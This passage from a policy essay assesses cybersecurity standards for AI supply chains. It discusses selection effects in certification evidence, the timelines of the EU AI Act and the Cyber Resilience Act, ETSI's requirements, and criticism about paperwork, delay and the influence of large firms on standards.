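The certified firms make 66% fewer claims even though the certificate has no effect. The difference is a selection effect, meaning it comes from which firms joined the scheme.

Selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole 92% gap. Even if every careful firm in the example got certified and no careless firm did, the gap would be only 80%. Selection alone could produce a 92% gap only if careful firms had less than a twelfth of the careless firms' risk. So the controls probably do some good, but the figure can't show how much. It also counts insurance claims, not attacks, so it leaves out incidents that were too small to claim for or that the firm never noticed.

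This evidence is also difficult to apply to AI supply chains, because Cyber Essentials mainly protects against common attacks from the internet that use a known flaw or a weak password. It could have protected the owners of the Ray clusters that anyone on the internet could reach, but it would have done less against the LiteLLM attacks, in which companies installed the malware themselves from a source they trusted.

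Better evidence could come from cases in which an outsider decides who has to comply, because careless suppliers would then have to comply along with careful ones. For example, if a government made a standard compulsory for some contracts, researchers could follow the affected suppliers before and after the change and compare them with similar companies that had no such contracts.

The AI Act's two new start dates offer a similar opportunity. From December 2027 to August 2028, the rules will apply to some high-risk systems but not yet to those in products with their own safety laws. Any comparison of the two groups would be rough, because eight months is short and a hiring tool faces different attackers from a medical device. But by then manufacturers will have been reporting incidents under the Cyber Resilience Act for more than a year. If ENISA published the totals by type of product, researchers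 would have figures that don't depend on voluntary disclosure. They would need to allow for better reporting, which raises the number of known incidents even if the number of attacks stays the same.

### Paperwork, delay and the influence of large firms

Critics of security standards complain that companies learn to produce documents instead of improving security. ETSI's standard gives this complaint some support, because many of its clauses require a plan, a policy or a record, and an operator can justify using a badly secured component partly by writing down the reason. For example, an auditor who checked only that LiteLLM had listed the keys to revoke after its leak in May would not have noticed that the master key still worked.

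Records are still useful when someone acts on them, as in the insurer's search for LiteLLM. Some of ETSI's requirements also go beyond paperwork. For example, a company must test its incident plan. The main weakness is that documents are much easier to audit than what staff routinely do. Auditors could put more weight on practical tests, such as asking for proof that a particular key no longer works.

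The delay to the AI Act supports the complaint that standards lag behind technology. The Commission requested the standards 18 months before Anthropic released MCP, which will be more than two years old by the time the cybersecurity standard is due. The EU made the problem worse by linking the law to the standards, since companies could cite missing standards as a reason to postpone the rules.

Some standards take less time. ETSI published its requirements as a technical specification in April 2025 and as a European standard eight months later. General rules also go out of date slowly. For example, ETSI's requirement to give an AI system only the permissions it needs applies to agents that use MCP, although the standard doesn't mention the protocol. A rule about a particular file format or type of login would go out of date much sooner.

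A draft standard normally goes out for comment and then to a formal vote. To speed up their work, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that key AI standards could skip the vote if the response in the comment round was positive. The committee will then deal with any comments in the next version of the standard. If a critic finds a real gap in a draft, companies might therefore gain legal protection from following the flawed version while the committee works on a better one. The two bodies call the measure exceptional and temporary.

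The third complaint is that large companies have too much influence because they can afford to send experts to committee meetings for years. In a case described by the European Ombudsman, a group writing a report on AI standards questioned the European Commission about the openness of CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on their AI committee. The usual reply is that others can also take part. Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that 17 partner organisations, including groups for trade unions, consumers and equality bodies, could comment on a related draft about quality management. National standards bodies had 12 weeks to vote and send comments. However, commenting on a finished draft gives an organisation less influence than helping to write it.

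There is little sign that company influence has weakened the supply chain clauses in particular. Fixing flaws promptly and limiting permissions costs large companies money too. Existing standards and the Cyber Resilience Act already cover much of the conventional cybersecurity that prEN 18282 leaves out, so the omission is not necessarily a concession to industry.

Large suppliers could benefit in a less deliberate way. If customers must assess every supplier and should check that it follows ETSI's standard, they will prefer suppliers with a compliance department and a certificate. Two volunteers who maintain a small library may do equally careful work but have no time to fill in questionnaires from hundreds of companies. NIST's advice to reuse software that others have already checked also steers customers towards large suppliers. Customers would probably get better-run suppliers on average,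 but more customers would depend on the same few suppliers.
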